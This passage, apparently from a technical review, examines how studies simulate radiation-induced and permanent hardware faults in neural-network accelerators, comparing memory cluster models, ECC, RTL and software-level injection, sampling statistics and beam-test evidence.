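The alternative is a stronger code. Mubarik and colleagues estimate that a code that corrects any two wrong bits takes about four times the circuit area of SECDED and corrects 52% of triple upsets. SECDED with three-way interleaving corrects all triple upsets and takes 85% of the stronger code's area. The paper gives inconsistent figures for SECDED without interleaving, which corrects no double upsets in one table and 52% of them in another. Zero is right if both bits are in the same word, and 52% is possible only if about half of the pairs are split between two words.

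Interleaving also matters without ECC because it can determine whether three upsets corrupt three bits in one weight or one bit in each of three weights. The two cases can affect a network very differently.

### How often one strike upsets several bits

*A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) takes the share of multi-cell upsets in SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, from an earlier simulation of neutron strikes. In that simulation, multi-cell upsets made up 29.1% of upset events at 45 nanometres and 38.5% at 32 nanometres. Current accelerators have much smaller transistors of a different shape, so these shares may not apply to them.

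Beam measurements exist for HBM2, the stacked DRAM that sits beside the processor on many GPUs. Sullivan, Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, exposed it to high-energy neutrons and sorted the errors by their position within a memory access, which carries 32 bytes of data:

| Wrong bits in one access | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| One bit | 73.98% |
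| Several bits in one byte | 22.56% |
| Several bits from one data pin | 0.19% |
| Two or three bits placed otherwise | 0.14% |
| Four or more bits in one step of the transfer | 0.90% |
| Four or more bits over several steps | 2.23% |

About 26% of the errors had more than one wrong bit, and 87% of those were confined to a single byte. If two wrong bits fell at random among the 256 data bits, they would share a byte only 2.7% of the time. A study that scatters extra flips at random would therefore rarely produce the most common kind of multi-bit error in this memory.

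The pattern matters for neural networks because a byte can hold a whole INT8 weight. In BF16, the upper byte holds the sign and seven of the eight exponent bits, so an error there can change a number enormously. Sullivan and colleagues propose several codes designed around these patterns that need no extra check bits, and the best reduce the risk of silent data corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with SECDED.

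Beam results can include errors that rarely occur in normal use. In the HBM2 tests, the intense beam damaged some cells, which then failed intermittently. According to ISIS's *NVIDIA uses ChipIr to reduce errors in GPU systems* (2022), the researchers had to separate these intermittent errors from the soft errors before they could tell which parts of the memory were most affected. Otherwise, one damaged cell can look like a series of new upsets.

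Multi-bit errors in a program's data can also start outside memory. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) describes a neutron test of a K40 GPU in which some destination registers had two, three or more flipped bits even with ECC on. ECC covered the register file, so the errors probably came from faults in unprotected logic.

### From measured clusters to injected faults

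A study can turn such measurements into a fault model in four steps:

1. Obtain the sizes and shapes of the clusters, with the share of strikes that cause each one.
2. Work out which number and which bit each upset cell holds.
3. Apply the memory's ECC to every affected word.
4. Inject all the remaining errors from one strike in the same run, and weight the result by how often that kind of cluster occurs.

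The shape of a cluster matters in the first step because four upset cells in a line affect different words from four in a square. The figures should also come from the same kind of memory as the one being modelled, and ideally from the same chip at the same voltage. Many DRAM chips have their own ECC, and *Bit-Exact ECC Recovery (BEER)* (2020) warns that this on-die ECC hides both the number and the positions of the original errors. A cluster measured at the chip's pins has already been through this correction, so applying the same on-die code again in step three would count its effect twice.

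The second step is often the hardest because manufacturers seldom publish their cell layouts. Researchers can sometimes infer a layout from beam data. If pairs of upsets appear together at the same distance in the address space far more often than chance would allow, the cells are probably neighbours. Researchers also need to know how the software stores each tensor (the array that holds a layer's weights or activations) and, on most computers, how the operating system maps the program's addresses to physical ones. If the layout remains unknown, testing several plausible layouts and reporting the range of results is better than assuming that consecutive bits of a tensor are physical neighbours.

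In the third step, a single wrong bit disappears, a detected error counts as a possible crash, and a false correction adds another flip. The rate of critical errors is then

critical SDC rate = strike rate × Σ_c (p_c · s_c · v_c)

Here p_c is the share of strikes that cause cluster c, s_c is the chance that the ECC passes wrong data without reporting an error, and v_c is the share of those cases in which the network's decision changes.

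### Why more flipped bits can do less harm

Flipping more bits in a number can cause a smaller error. In INT8, the top bit (bit 7) counts as −128, while bits 6 and 5 count as +64 and +32. The number 23 is 00010111 in binary. Flipping only bit 7 gives 10010111, or −105, a change of 128. Flipping bits 5, 6 and 7 gives 11110111, or −9, a change of only 32, because bits 5 and 6 add back 96 of the 128 that bit 7 subtracts.

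The result depends on the starting value:

| Flipped bits | 23 becomes | Change | 87 becomes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −105 | −128 | −41 | −128 |
| 6 and 7 | −41 | −64 | −105 | −192 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | −9 | −32 | −73 | −160 |

For any value from −32 to 31, the top three bits are identical, and flipping all of them changes the value by exactly 32 because their effects partly cancel. This is common because weights are usually close to zero. For larger values such as 87, a cluster of flips can change the value more than any single flip. The extreme case is 127, which becomes −128 if all eight bits flip.

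A single-bit study of INT8 weights can overestimate or underestimate the harm of a cluster of bit flips. Averages over random bits hide this, so a study should record the size of the numerical error as well as the number of flips.

### Neighbouring flips in floating-point numbers

In a floating-point number, the harm done by a cluster of flipped bits usually depends on the highest bit flipped. Mubarik and colleagues tested this on 16 models, including language models, image generators and image classifiers. They flipped the same bit position in every number of a chosen intermediate result, starting from the lowest mantissa bit, and counted how many positions were safe. A position was safe if flipping it lowered a classifier's accuracy by no more than one percentage point, or raised a language model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by no more than 1%.

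They then flipped two or three adjacent bits. For the most sensitive model in each format, the number of safe positions was:

| Format | One bit | Two adjacent bits | Three adjacent bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 6 | at least 5 | at least 4 |
| BF16 | 4 | at least 3 | at least 2 |
| FP32 | 15 | at least 14 | at least 13 |

Each extra adjacent flip removes at most one safe starting position. Much of this follows from how the positions are counted. In FP16, bits 0 to 5 are safe, so a pair starting at bit 4 hits only safe bits, while a pair starting at bit 5 also hits bit 6. The experiment also showed that several flips within the safe region are harmless together. This is plausible because flipping bits 4 and 5 changes the mantissa by at most 48 steps, less than the 64 steps from a single flip in bit 6.

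The safe region varies between models. Text-to-image models set the limits for FP16 and BF16, while the five language models tolerated errors in the lowest 9 or 10 bits of FP16. Mubarik and colleagues use the limits to design a memory that fully protects weights but leaves the low bits of intermediate results without ECC. Their ECC circuit is 27.8% smaller than one that protects every bit equally.

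Corrupting every number in a result is far harsher than a particle strike, so the evidence that some positions are safe is more convincing. For the same reason, the test cannot estimate the probability that one strike causes a failure. The adjacent-bit test covers only clusters of two or three bits within one floating-point number. It does not cover integers or the larger errors that made up about 3% of the HBM2 results.

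### Long bursts in a quantized network

Ma and Bloom tested much longer clusters in small INT8 networks for six prediction tasks, such as estimating house prices or the remaining life of a jet engine. In their model, a strike flips a run of m consecutive bits, and long runs are rarer according to a power law:

P(m) = m^−2.2 ÷ 1.49, for m from 1 to 256

About 67% of strikes flip one bit, 15% flip two and 6% flip three. The 33% that flip more than one bit account for 75% of all flipped bits, because a few of them flip very long runs of bits.

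Ma and Bloom chose the exponent of 2.2 so that 33% of strikes would be multi-bit, a share between those simulated for 45 and 32 nanometres. This share does not determine how long the runs are. A different formula could also make 33% of strikes multi-bit but produce almost no runs longer than four bits.

Run length matters for ECC because, with four-way interleaving, a run of five or more bits leaves at least two wrong bits in some word. Under the formula, such runs make up 9% of strikes. If strikes hit an 8 MB memory at the 64,000 FIT implied by Mubarik and colleagues' assumption, about 5,800 FIT would be errors that SECDED cannot correct. Mubarik and colleagues' own estimate for that memory with SECDED is about 0.004 FIT, which requires that clusters practically never leave two wrong bits in a word. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million because they rest on different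 assumptions about clusters.

Ma and Bloom test a network that repairs itself. During training, they push each row of weights towards a combination of up to 32 fixed cosine waves. When the network runs, the software approximates each row with these waves, looks for weights that fit badly, and rebuilds them from the weights that fit. It treats activations in a similar way. They combine this with fault-aware training, which injects faults while the network trains so that it learns to tolerate them.

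The self-repairing network tolerated a median of 2.04 times as many wrong bits as an unprotected one before its prediction error rose 5% above that of the undamaged network. For SECDED with four-way interleaving, the figure was 1.62. For a 50% rise, the figures were 1.96 and 1.07. When few bits were wrong, SECDED usually did better. Repair also roughly doubled the arithmetic, or more than doubled it for single inputs, and raised the error of undamaged networks by about 2% on average and 11.8% in the worst case.

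The ranking depends on the assumed share of multi-bit strikes. At 10%, SECDED tolerated more wrong bits at the 5% threshold, while at 40% the self-repairing network tolerated 1.31 times as many as SECDED. Changing the maximum run length by a factor of 32 made little difference. Ma and Bloom also treat neighbouring bits in the software's address space as physical neighbours, which they acknowledge is unfair to interleaved SECDED.

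Their thresholds correspond to many strikes. In the most fragile task, the unprotected network's error rose by 5% when about 340 of its 538,056 bits were wrong, which takes almost 130 strikes. Ma and Bloom estimate that this many strikes would take 1.7 years to accumulate in low Earth orbit. Flying for 10,000 hours would flip only about 0.2 bits, and they conclude that the method has no use in aircraft or on the ground. Even in orbit, a memory with SECDED that is scrubbed daily would seldom have more than one error in a word, except for errors caused by long runs.

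### Training against many separate upsets

Fault-aware training can also help without self-repair, but its best-known gains are against accumulated upsets. In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025) flipped a chosen number of random bits throughout a network in each inference. They state that they ignore MBUs, so "multiple" in the title means separate single-bit upsets.

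The experiments tested a small classifier on handwritten digits and a larger network, MobileNetV2, on small colour photographs. Both used 8-bit weights and activations, with 32-bit biases and running totals. The 32-bit values were more fragile because their top bits are normally unused, so a flip there creates an error far larger than the original number.

These huge errors also made training unstable. Vinck and colleagues therefore assumed that hardware protects the 32-bit values and injected faults only into the 8-bit ones during fault-aware training. For a 1% loss of accuracy, the digit classifier tolerated over 50% more faults than a normally trained one, and MobileNetV2 tolerated three times as many. The training did not reduce either network's accuracy when there were no faults.

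They trained each network with the same number of faults as they later used to test it, which is a favourable setup because engineers seldom know that number in advance. It is unclear whether the gain extends to clusters, but Ma and Bloom offer some indirect evidence. They trained their networks by blanking out blocks of inputs and weights or reversing the signs of blocks of weights. When they instead trained with the same bit-flip bursts as in their tests, the results differed by only 3.3% on average. The exact fault pattern may therefore matter less in training than in testing, at least for small networks that also repair themselves.

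### Replaying faults from a neutron beam

A researcher can avoid inventing a formula for clusters by recording real ones and injecting them. Matana Luza, Ruospo and colleagues (2021), in *Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors*, did this with a 64-megabit DRAM chip that has no ECC. In about 45 hours at ChipIr, they found three kinds of fault:

| Fault | Cross section | Rate at sea level for the whole chip |
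|---|---|---|
| Single-bit upset | 2.86 × 10⁻¹⁷ cm² per bit | 25 FIT |
| Stuck bit | 1.48 × 10⁻¹⁷ cm² per bit | 13 FIT |
| Block error | 4.48 × 10⁻¹¹ cm² per chip | 0.58 FIT |

A block error affects a long series of up to 2,048 addresses, probably because a shared circuit that reads the cells temporarily fails. They made up only about 1.5% of the events, but a single block error can corrupt thousands of bits. ECC that corrects one bit per word cannot repair them, and interleaving may not help when the fault is in a circuit that many words share.

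The team then wrote an emulator, a program that runs a network while a second process injects faults into its weights and biases at random moments. For upsets and stuck bits, it chooses random positions and calculates the expected number per run:

events per run = cross section per bit × bits used × neutron flux × running time

For block errors, it replays the 37 blocks recorded during beam testing. It translates their physical addresses into the program's addresses and injects a fault wherever a block overlaps the network's parameters.

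The network was LeNet-5, a small digit classifier with 61,470 parameters, in three number formats. The block errors affected them very differently:

| | FP32 | INT16 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded blocks that overlapped the parameters | 17 | 11 | 15 |
| Blocks that made all later predictions wrong | 7 | 4 | 1 |

In FP32, the damaging blocks set exponent bits to 1. An exponent of all 1s can mean "not a number", and any sum that includes such a value is also "not a number", so the error spreads to the output. In INT16, one block set every weight in the first layer to zero, which made the output the same for every image. Others set the sign bits to 1, which made all the weights of a layer negative. The network replaces negative results with zero between layers, so these errors also erased all information about the image.

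At 16 bits per address, 2,048 addresses hold 32,768 bits, yet Matana Luza and colleagues list one injected block with 972,960 faults in the FP32 network. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the larger one includes the same bits more than once or combines several events. The emulator also keeps the faulty bits stuck for the rest of the run, whereas the team describes the original errors as intermittent. Both the high fault count and the stuck bits could make block errors look more destructive than they were.

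To check the emulator, the team ran the same networks in the beam with their parameters in the same type of memory. Some failures looked the same in both settings, such as an FP32 network returning "not a number" for every class and an INT16 network returning only zeros. All the INT8 runs in the beam gave the expected accuracy, which fits that format's resilience in the emulator.

The match in failure rates is less informative because the beam test had so few runs. In the emulator, one of 50 FP32 runs with a single-bit upset lost accuracy, and in the beam, one of 17 completed FP32 runs did. The beam result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 29%. The comparison therefore supports the emulator's predictions of how the network fails much better than its predictions of how often it fails.

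The average accuracies also depend on when the fault occurs, so they describe the damage less well than the accuracy after the fault does. If a block error reduces accuracy from 99% to 10% at a random moment in a run, accuracy over the whole run will average about 55%, because on average half the images are classified before the error.

Finally, the emulator normally generates events at the beam's rate, about a billion times the natural one, and some experiments multiply that by up to 100. At the highest rate, the FP32 network accumulated 2,150 stuck bits over 50 runs. The beam exposure that produced the fault data was equivalent to about seven million years at sea level. Injecting a single stuck bit is reasonable, because one neutron can damage a cell in ordinary use, but no device on the ground will accumulate thousands of stuck bits from neutrons.

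## Choosing the design level at which to inject faults

A researcher can simulate a memory upset by changing a stored number, because the wrong bit is part of that number. Faults in logic are harder to simulate because one wrong bit in a scheduler or a multiplier can cause many different errors. Predicting those errors takes a more detailed hardware model, which usually runs far more slowly.

### What each level can reach

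Engineers write a chip's design as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies the registers and the logic between them, cycle by cycle. A register consists of flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit and update it on a clock tick. Software tools then translate the RTL code into logic gates. Researchers can inject faults into either description, or into the software that runs on the chip:

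| Level | Where faults can go | What is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model tensors | weights and activations | addresses, instructions, control logic |
| Machine instructions | registers and results that a program can access, including addresses | schedulers, pipeline registers and other hidden hardware |
| RTL | every flip-flop and signal in the code | pulses in individual gates |
| Gates | every gate and the wires between them | the physical shape of the pulse |

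Tensor injection needs only a trained model, so it can begin before the chip exists. Instruction-level injection needs the real processor, and RTL injection needs the chip design's source code, which chipmakers rarely publish. Some researchers use microarchitectural simulators, which model a processor's main units in less detail than RTL. Chai and colleagues point out that these simulators run orders of magnitude slower than real GPUs and represent older designs, because the details of the newest ones are secret.

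A single fault injection can take seconds or hours, depending on the design level. In *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems* (Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues, 2025), a tensor-level injection took 2.8 seconds on average. An injection into a real FPGA accelerator took 10.5 seconds, mostly to reload the chip's configuration. Fernandes dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection*, estimate that one RTL injection into a complete GPU program would take over ten hours on a 12-processor server. Testing every possible fault is feasible only for tiny workloads. For one 7×7 convolutional layer, *Thales* (2022) reports 2.629 billion RTL injections, which took 216,000 processor hours.

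Gate-level simulation is slower still, but it shows when several flip-flops capture the same pulse, which an RTL study that flips only one flip-flop per run misses. In *Representing Gate-Level SET Faults by Multiple SEU Faults at RTL*, Bagbaba, Jenihhin and colleagues (2020) work out which flip-flops a pulse in a given gate can reach, then flip them together in the faster RTL simulation. This can reduce the number of faults to inject by a factor of tens to hundreds.

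### Following one fault through a systolic array

SystemVerilog, a common language for RTL code, has two commands that make injection simple. The "force" command overrides a signal with a chosen value, and "release" returns control to the circuit. Jonckers and colleagues used both in their 2025 study of an 8-bit systolic accelerator. For each faulty run, they chose a flip-flop and a clock cycle at random, forced the flip-flop to the wrong value at that cycle, and then released it. The wrong bit remains until the circuit next writes to that flip-flop. They compared the output with that of a fault-free run on the same image, as in tensor-level studies.

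To see how the error spreads, suppose an array has two rows and two columns, with weights 3 and 1 in the left column and −2 and 4 in the right. It processes the inputs (5, 2) and then (1, 6). The hardware divides each sum by 8, rounds the result, clips it to 8 bits and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Fault | Sums for first input | Outputs for first input | Outputs for second input |
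|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17, −2 | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Weight 3 becomes 19 | 97, −2 | 12, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Activation 5 becomes 21 | 65, −34 | 8, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Partial sum 15 becomes 14 | 16, −2 | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Partial sum 15 becomes 31 | 33, −2 | 4, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Bit 20 of partial sum 15 flips | 1,048,593, −2 | 127, 0 | 1, 3 |

The wrong weight affects the left column for both inputs, but it would not affect an input whose activation in that row was zero. The wrong activation moves right and changes both sums, although ReLU masks the error in the second. If the flip had happened after the first column, it would have affected only the second column. The effect of a wrong partial sum ranges from nothing to the largest possible value, depending on which bit is wrong.

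Faults in control bits can do more damage. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemmini, an open-source systolic array, in a mode where each unit keeps its running total in place. Each unit has a "valid" bit that marks incoming data as usable. If a fault clears this bit, the unit skips one multiplication. A "propagate" bit makes the unit replace its total with the one from the unit above, which should happen only while the array loads biases or outputs its results. If a fault sets this bit during a calculation, the unit overwrites its total and passes the bit down the column. In an 8×8 array, a fault in the top row can therefore corrupt all eight totals in its column, while a fault in the bottom row corrupts only one.

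Injecting one fault per run is realistic for upsets. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* that an 8×8 array running at 100 MHz in geostationary orbit has about a 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ chance of an upset in any one clock cycle. Even if an inference took a million cycles, two upsets would almost never occur in the same inference.

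### Which registers are most sensitive

The 2025 study tested three small networks. Two classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and one classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of faults that changed the predicted class, for the most sensitive group of registers:

| Network and data | Accuracy without faults | Highest critical share |
|---|---|---|
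| Three fully connected layers, MNIST | 96.9% | about 25% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 70.8% | about 30% |

Jonckers and colleagues divided the registers into four groups: 8-bit registers in the array, 32-bit registers in the array, 32-bit accumulators and post-processing registers. The 32-bit registers were by far the most sensitive, especially the accumulators. Faults in their high bits can create huge errors, and an accumulator holds its total for many cycles, so a fault has more time to hit it. Faults in the 8-bit weight and activation registers rarely changed the predicted class. The 32-bit registers in the array became less sensitive as the array grew.

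LeNet was over ten times more fragile on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which Jonckers and colleagues attribute to its lower accuracy on CIFAR-10. A less certain network does have less margin for error, but the data and the network's input layer also changed. They also compared each prediction with the fault-free prediction instead of the correct answer. The fault-free network was wrong about 29% of the time on CIFAR-10, so some "critical" errors there may have replaced one wrong class with another.

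The 2024 study by Jonckers and colleagues gave different results from the 2025 tests on whole networks because it measured whether a fault changed the result of one pass through the accelerator. They fed the hardware random numbers resembling typical weights and activations. In 10 million runs, faults in the final 8-bit registers were among the most likely to change the result, because little or no later processing could hide them. Faults in the 32-bit registers reached the output less often but caused larger errors, and those registers mattered most in the 2025 tests. For these designs, the size of an error after one layer is a better guide to critical failures than the probability of an error there.

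Both studies report results only for data registers. In the 32×32 array in *Thales*, 17% of the flip-flops held control signals.

### Why software results can be too high or too low

Tonetto and colleagues injected nearly 42 million faults into ten INT8 image classifiers, some in software variables and some in the RTL model of the array. The software faults changed the predicted class in 2.98% of cases on average, compared with 0.55% for the RTL faults. Software injection overestimates the risk here because it doesn't account for faults that the hardware masks.

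Two of the ten networks, both vision transformers, account for much of this gap, and without them the ratio falls from about 5 to about 3. Software injection also changed the ranking. It made DeiT-T, one of the transformers, look almost four times as fragile as MobileNetV2, while in the RTL results MobileNetV2 was slightly more fragile, at 1.00% against 0.91%.

Buccellato and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that tensor-level injection underestimates the impact of faults, but their results support this only for faults that had some effect. They tested 14 networks on 500 images each. Across all injected faults, hardware faults, which were injected into the FPGA's configuration, caused at least one misclassification in 12.5% of cases, compared with 49.7% for weight faults and 19.2% for activation faults. Among faults that had some effect, 90% of the hardware faults changed at least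 one class, compared with about 50% of the weight faults and 25% of the activation faults. The hardware also ran in INT8 while the software models used FP32, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the injection level. About 1.1% of the hardware faults made the device hang or crash, which never happened in the tensor-level tests.

Separating two probabilities resolves the apparent conflict:

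chance of a critical error = chance that the fault reaches the software × chance that the resulting error changes the decision

Tensor-level injection is too pessimistic in treating every fault as one that reaches the software. It can also be too optimistic, because it often models the resulting error as a single flipped bit. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low.

Where RTL code is available, a hybrid simulation can avoid most of this problem while adding little run time. Tonetto and colleagues run the network in PyTorch and simulate only the small block of the matrix multiplication that contains the fault in RTL. Simulating the first layer of ResNet50 on a complete chip with an 8×8 array took 76 minutes, while simulating only the array took less than six seconds. Whole test campaigns took 6% longer than software injection. The method saves time by leaving out the memories and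 controllers around the array, so it cannot test faults in them.

### Recording error patterns and replaying them

For GPUs, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues developed a two-level method in their 2021 paper. They injected faults into an RTL model during short calculations, recorded the resulting errors, and then reproduced these errors in full programs on a real GPU:

1. They ran 12 common machine instructions and an 8×8 matrix multiplication on FlexGripPlus, an open RTL model of an NVIDIA GPU, with one fault per run. In total they injected about 1.7 million faults into the schedulers, pipeline registers and arithmetic units.
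2. For each wrong result, they recorded the relative error (the size of the error divided by the correct value) and how many threads were affected. For the matrix multiplication, they also recorded which elements were wrong.
3. They ran full programs on the real GPU. In each run, a modified version of NVBitFI chose an instruction, drew an error from those recorded for that instruction and a similar input, and applied it to the result.

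A crash or hang in the RTL simulation doesn't need replaying, but it must still count as a DUE in the final estimate. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues saw no DUEs when they replayed about 48,000 errors, which took 350 GPU hours. Injecting the same number of faults at RTL would have taken nearly 55 years.

The recorded errors were very different from single bit flips. When a scheduler fault corrupted results, it affected an average of 28 of the 32 threads in a warp, and the warp-wide faults in the later beam comparison are based on this result. In the matrix multiplication, scheduler faults most often corrupted the whole output, while pipeline faults most often corrupted a row. But the numerical errors were usually moderate, and relative errors above 100 were rare, so replacing results with random bits exaggerates the effect of these faults.

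Single bit flips changed YOLOv3's output in 17% of runs, and recorded errors in one thread changed it in 27%. For LeNet, neither type of error ever changed the class, but 20% of the corrupted matrix blocks did. The position and number of wrong values can therefore matter even when each value is only moderately wrong.

The method also works for permanent faults. Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2023) injected 583,000 of them into gate-level models of GPU units and reproduced the effects in software, which cut the evaluation time from several years to hundreds of hours.

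### The limits of borrowed patterns

Error patterns from one chip may not apply to another. FlexGripPlus models NVIDIA's old G80 design, which has no tensor cores. The configuration in the study processed each 32-thread warp in four groups of eight, and some pipeline faults corrupted about two of the groups. A chip that handles all 32 threads at once would probably produce a different pattern. In a systolic array, the pattern depends on the array's size and on whether the weights or the partial sums stay in place.

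The effect of a fault also depends on the workload. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested single instructions, scheduler faults were less likely to have an effect than pipeline faults. In matrix multiplication, scheduler faults were the more likely to have an effect, because the threads interact and make heavier use of the scheduler. Pipeline errors also appeared in rows partly because the software calculated the matrix row by row. The 12 instructions tested make up just over 70% of those that common programs execute, so the recorded errors don't cover the rest. The median relative error also varied with the input range, by up to 30% for multiplication and for combined multiplication and addition, but by only about 1% for the other instructions.

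Changing the number format from FP32 to INT8 causes a more basic problem. If an instruction should return the INT8 value 5, a relative error below 10% rounds away, while any increase of more than about 24 times the correct value clips to 127. If the correct result is zero, its relative error is undefined, and multiplying by a recorded error leaves it at zero. Networks that use ReLU produce many zeros, so transferring the recorded errors directly could miss many errors. It would be safer to repeat the RTL recordings in INT8, or at least to record absolute errors as well and apply INT8 rounding and clipping.

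### How many faults to inject

The usual formula for the sample size comes from the 2009 paper *Statistical Fault Injection*. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, explain how to apply it to neural networks:

n = N ÷ [1 + e² · (N − 1) ÷ (t² · p · (1 − p))]

Here n is the number of injections, N the number of possible faults, e the margin of error and p the expected share of faults that cause a failure. The constant t is 1.96 for 95% confidence and about 2.58 for 99%. When N is much larger than n, the margin is approximately

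e = t · √(p · (1 − p) ÷ n)

Researchers often assume that p is 0.5 because that value requires the largest sample, so the margin will hold whatever the true value is. With p at 0.5, 2,000 injections give a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 2,000), or about 2.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Halving the margin requires four times as many injections, and a margin of one point requires about 9,600.

A one-point margin of error is of little use when failures are rare. At the systolic array's average critical error rate of 0.55%, 2,000 injections would produce only about 11 critical errors, and the margin would be about 0.32 points, more than half of the estimate. Reducing the margin to a tenth of the estimate would take about 69,000 injections.

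A sample large enough for a whole network may also be too small to compare its layers. ResNet-20 has 17.2 million possible stuck bits in its weights. A margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence requires 16,625 injections, but only 27 of these would fall in the first layer, where the margin would be about 25 points. Ruospo and colleagues calculated that sampling every bit position in every layer separately takes 4.9 million injections. They reduced this to 207,837 by assuming a lower failure probability p for bits whose flips change the weights only slightly, and checked the results against an exhaustive test that took 37 days.

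The formula also assumes independent trials, but Tonetto and colleagues drew their inputs from only 640 images. Injecting more faults while processing the same images gives more information about how the network behaves on those images but little about how it would behave on others.

### Why the weights soon matter more

Once the sampling error is small, the main uncertainty is often how much each part of the chip should count. In the FlexGripPlus model, the pipeline registers contain 10,949 flip-flops and the scheduler 3,358. Suppose that 10,000 injections into each show that 1% of pipeline faults and 6% of scheduler faults cause critical errors. The combined estimate depends on the weights:

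| Assumption | Critical errors per upset |
|---|---|
| Both components count equally | 3.5% |
| Every flip-flop is equally likely to be upset | 2.2% |
| A scheduler flip-flop is a third as likely to be upset | 1.5% |

With components weighted by their number of flip-flops, the sampling margin is about 0.2 points. More injections could remove at most that 0.2, while weighting both components equally adds 1.3 points. Flip-flop counts also matter when choosing what to protect. Jonckers and colleagues (2024) recommend protecting the 32-bit registers partly because they contain the most flip-flops, even though each fault there was fairly unlikely to reach the output.

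Bires and colleagues found a similar effect at the tensor level. For the first layer of the network DeiT-Tiny, an older sampling method used 139,778 injections and theirs used 1,042. The two methods gave somewhat different failure rates for some layers, but the estimates matched once the team weighted the older method's results by how often each range of values occurs.

Finding the right weight for each kind of signal can be difficult. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026), which examines a circuit for the Belle II particle physics experiment, treats all RTL signals alike because separating storage from other logic would have required unreliable or vendor-specific tools. Even with an exact count of flip-flops, the rate at which each kind is upset has to come from the manufacturer or from beam tests.

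## Testing inference on hardware with permanent faults

A broken wire in a multiplier can corrupt every calculation the multiplier performs, in every layer and for every input, until someone replaces the chip or stops using that part of it, whereas a transient upset usually corrupts only one calculation. Researchers studying permanent faults therefore measure how accurate a network is on a particular damaged chip, rather than how often a random fault changes an answer.

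### Where permanent faults come from

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) trace permanent faults to manufacturing and wear. Some defective chips pass the factory's tests and fail only in real use. Others contain a weak structure that breaks early in the chip's life. Healthy chips also wear out as current slowly moves metal atoms along the wires, the insulation inside transistors breaks down, and ageing transistors switch more slowly.

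Engineers describe most of these defects as stuck-at faults, in which a wire or storage element always carries the same bit, or as delay faults, in which the signal reaches the right value too late. For example, if the clock allows 1,000 picoseconds per cycle and a path needs 950, a worn transistor that adds 80 picoseconds makes the signal arrive 30 picoseconds late, and the register captures an old or partly updated value. Slowing the clock to 1,100 picoseconds per cycle removes the error.

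Whether a delay fault causes an error also depends on the data. In an adder, the slowest signal is usually the carry. Adding 1 to 01111111 sends a carry through seven bits, while adding 1 to 01000000 produces no carry, so a slow carry path may fail on the first sum but never on the second. The order of operations matters too. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) reports two ways of reordering a network's computation that cut timing errors by average factors of 4.9 and 7.8.

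Delay faults are hard to simulate on a large scale, so researchers often inject stuck-at faults instead. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) defend this choice by arguing that both kinds of fault reach the output through the same logic and so leave similar error patterns. This argument supports using stuck-at studies to learn which outputs go wrong, but not how often they do, since a slow wire causes an error only when its signal changes and arrives late.

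### What a short beam test can produce

A few hours in a neutron beam can destroy a part through latch-up, but cannot reproduce a manufacturing defect or years of wear. Neutrons can also displace atoms in the chip, but this generally does not affect CMOS, the technology used in nearly all digital logic, according to *Radiation Risks and Mitigation in Electronic Systems* (2016).

DRAM stores each bit as a small charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every cell many times a second. Slight damage can make a cell leak too fast to hold its bit until the next refresh. In *Neutron-Induced Effects on a Self-Refresh DRAM*, Matana Luza, Söderström and colleagues (2022) found that the number of stuck bits grew with the neutron fluence. Some cells failed on every later read and others only for a while. Heating the chips afterwards partly reversed the damage.

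These cells could still hold a correct value briefly. In one test, they returned the right value in five reads immediately after a write, then the wrong one on the next pass through the memory a few seconds later. A simulation that fixes the bit at 0 or 1 is therefore reasonable for weights, which stay in memory for a long time, but overstates the errors in activations that the chip reads back at once.

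This damage builds up unnaturally fast in a beam, as it did in the HBM2 tests by Sullivan and colleagues. Even so, Matana Luza, Söderström and colleagues (2020) saw no gradual loss of accuracy as stuck bits built up when they ran LeNet-5 from irradiated DRAM in *Investigating the Impact of Radiation-Induced Soft Errors*. Researchers who want to study stuck wires and slow paths in logic have to simulate them or find chips that already have them.

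### Which outputs one faulty unit corrupts

Consider a systolic array with 256 rows and 256 columns that holds its weights in place. Each column computes one output channel at a time. A layer with 512 output channels is too wide, so the software processes channels 0 to 255 first and channels 256 to 511 afterwards. The rows divide up the input channels in the same way:

column = output channel mod 256, row = input channel mod 256

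A faulty multiplier in column 37 corrupts channel 37, channel 293 and every 256th channel after that, because they all go through the same column. A 2,048-channel layer would have eight corrupted channels, while a layer with only 30 channels would have none because it would not use column 37.

The fault affects these channels at every position in every image. Suppose the layer has 512 input channels and 3×3 filters, and produces a 14×14 grid for each output channel. The faulty unit then handles 36 of the layer's 2.4 million weights and does 7,056 multiplications per image. It can corrupt 392 outputs, or 0.4% of the total.

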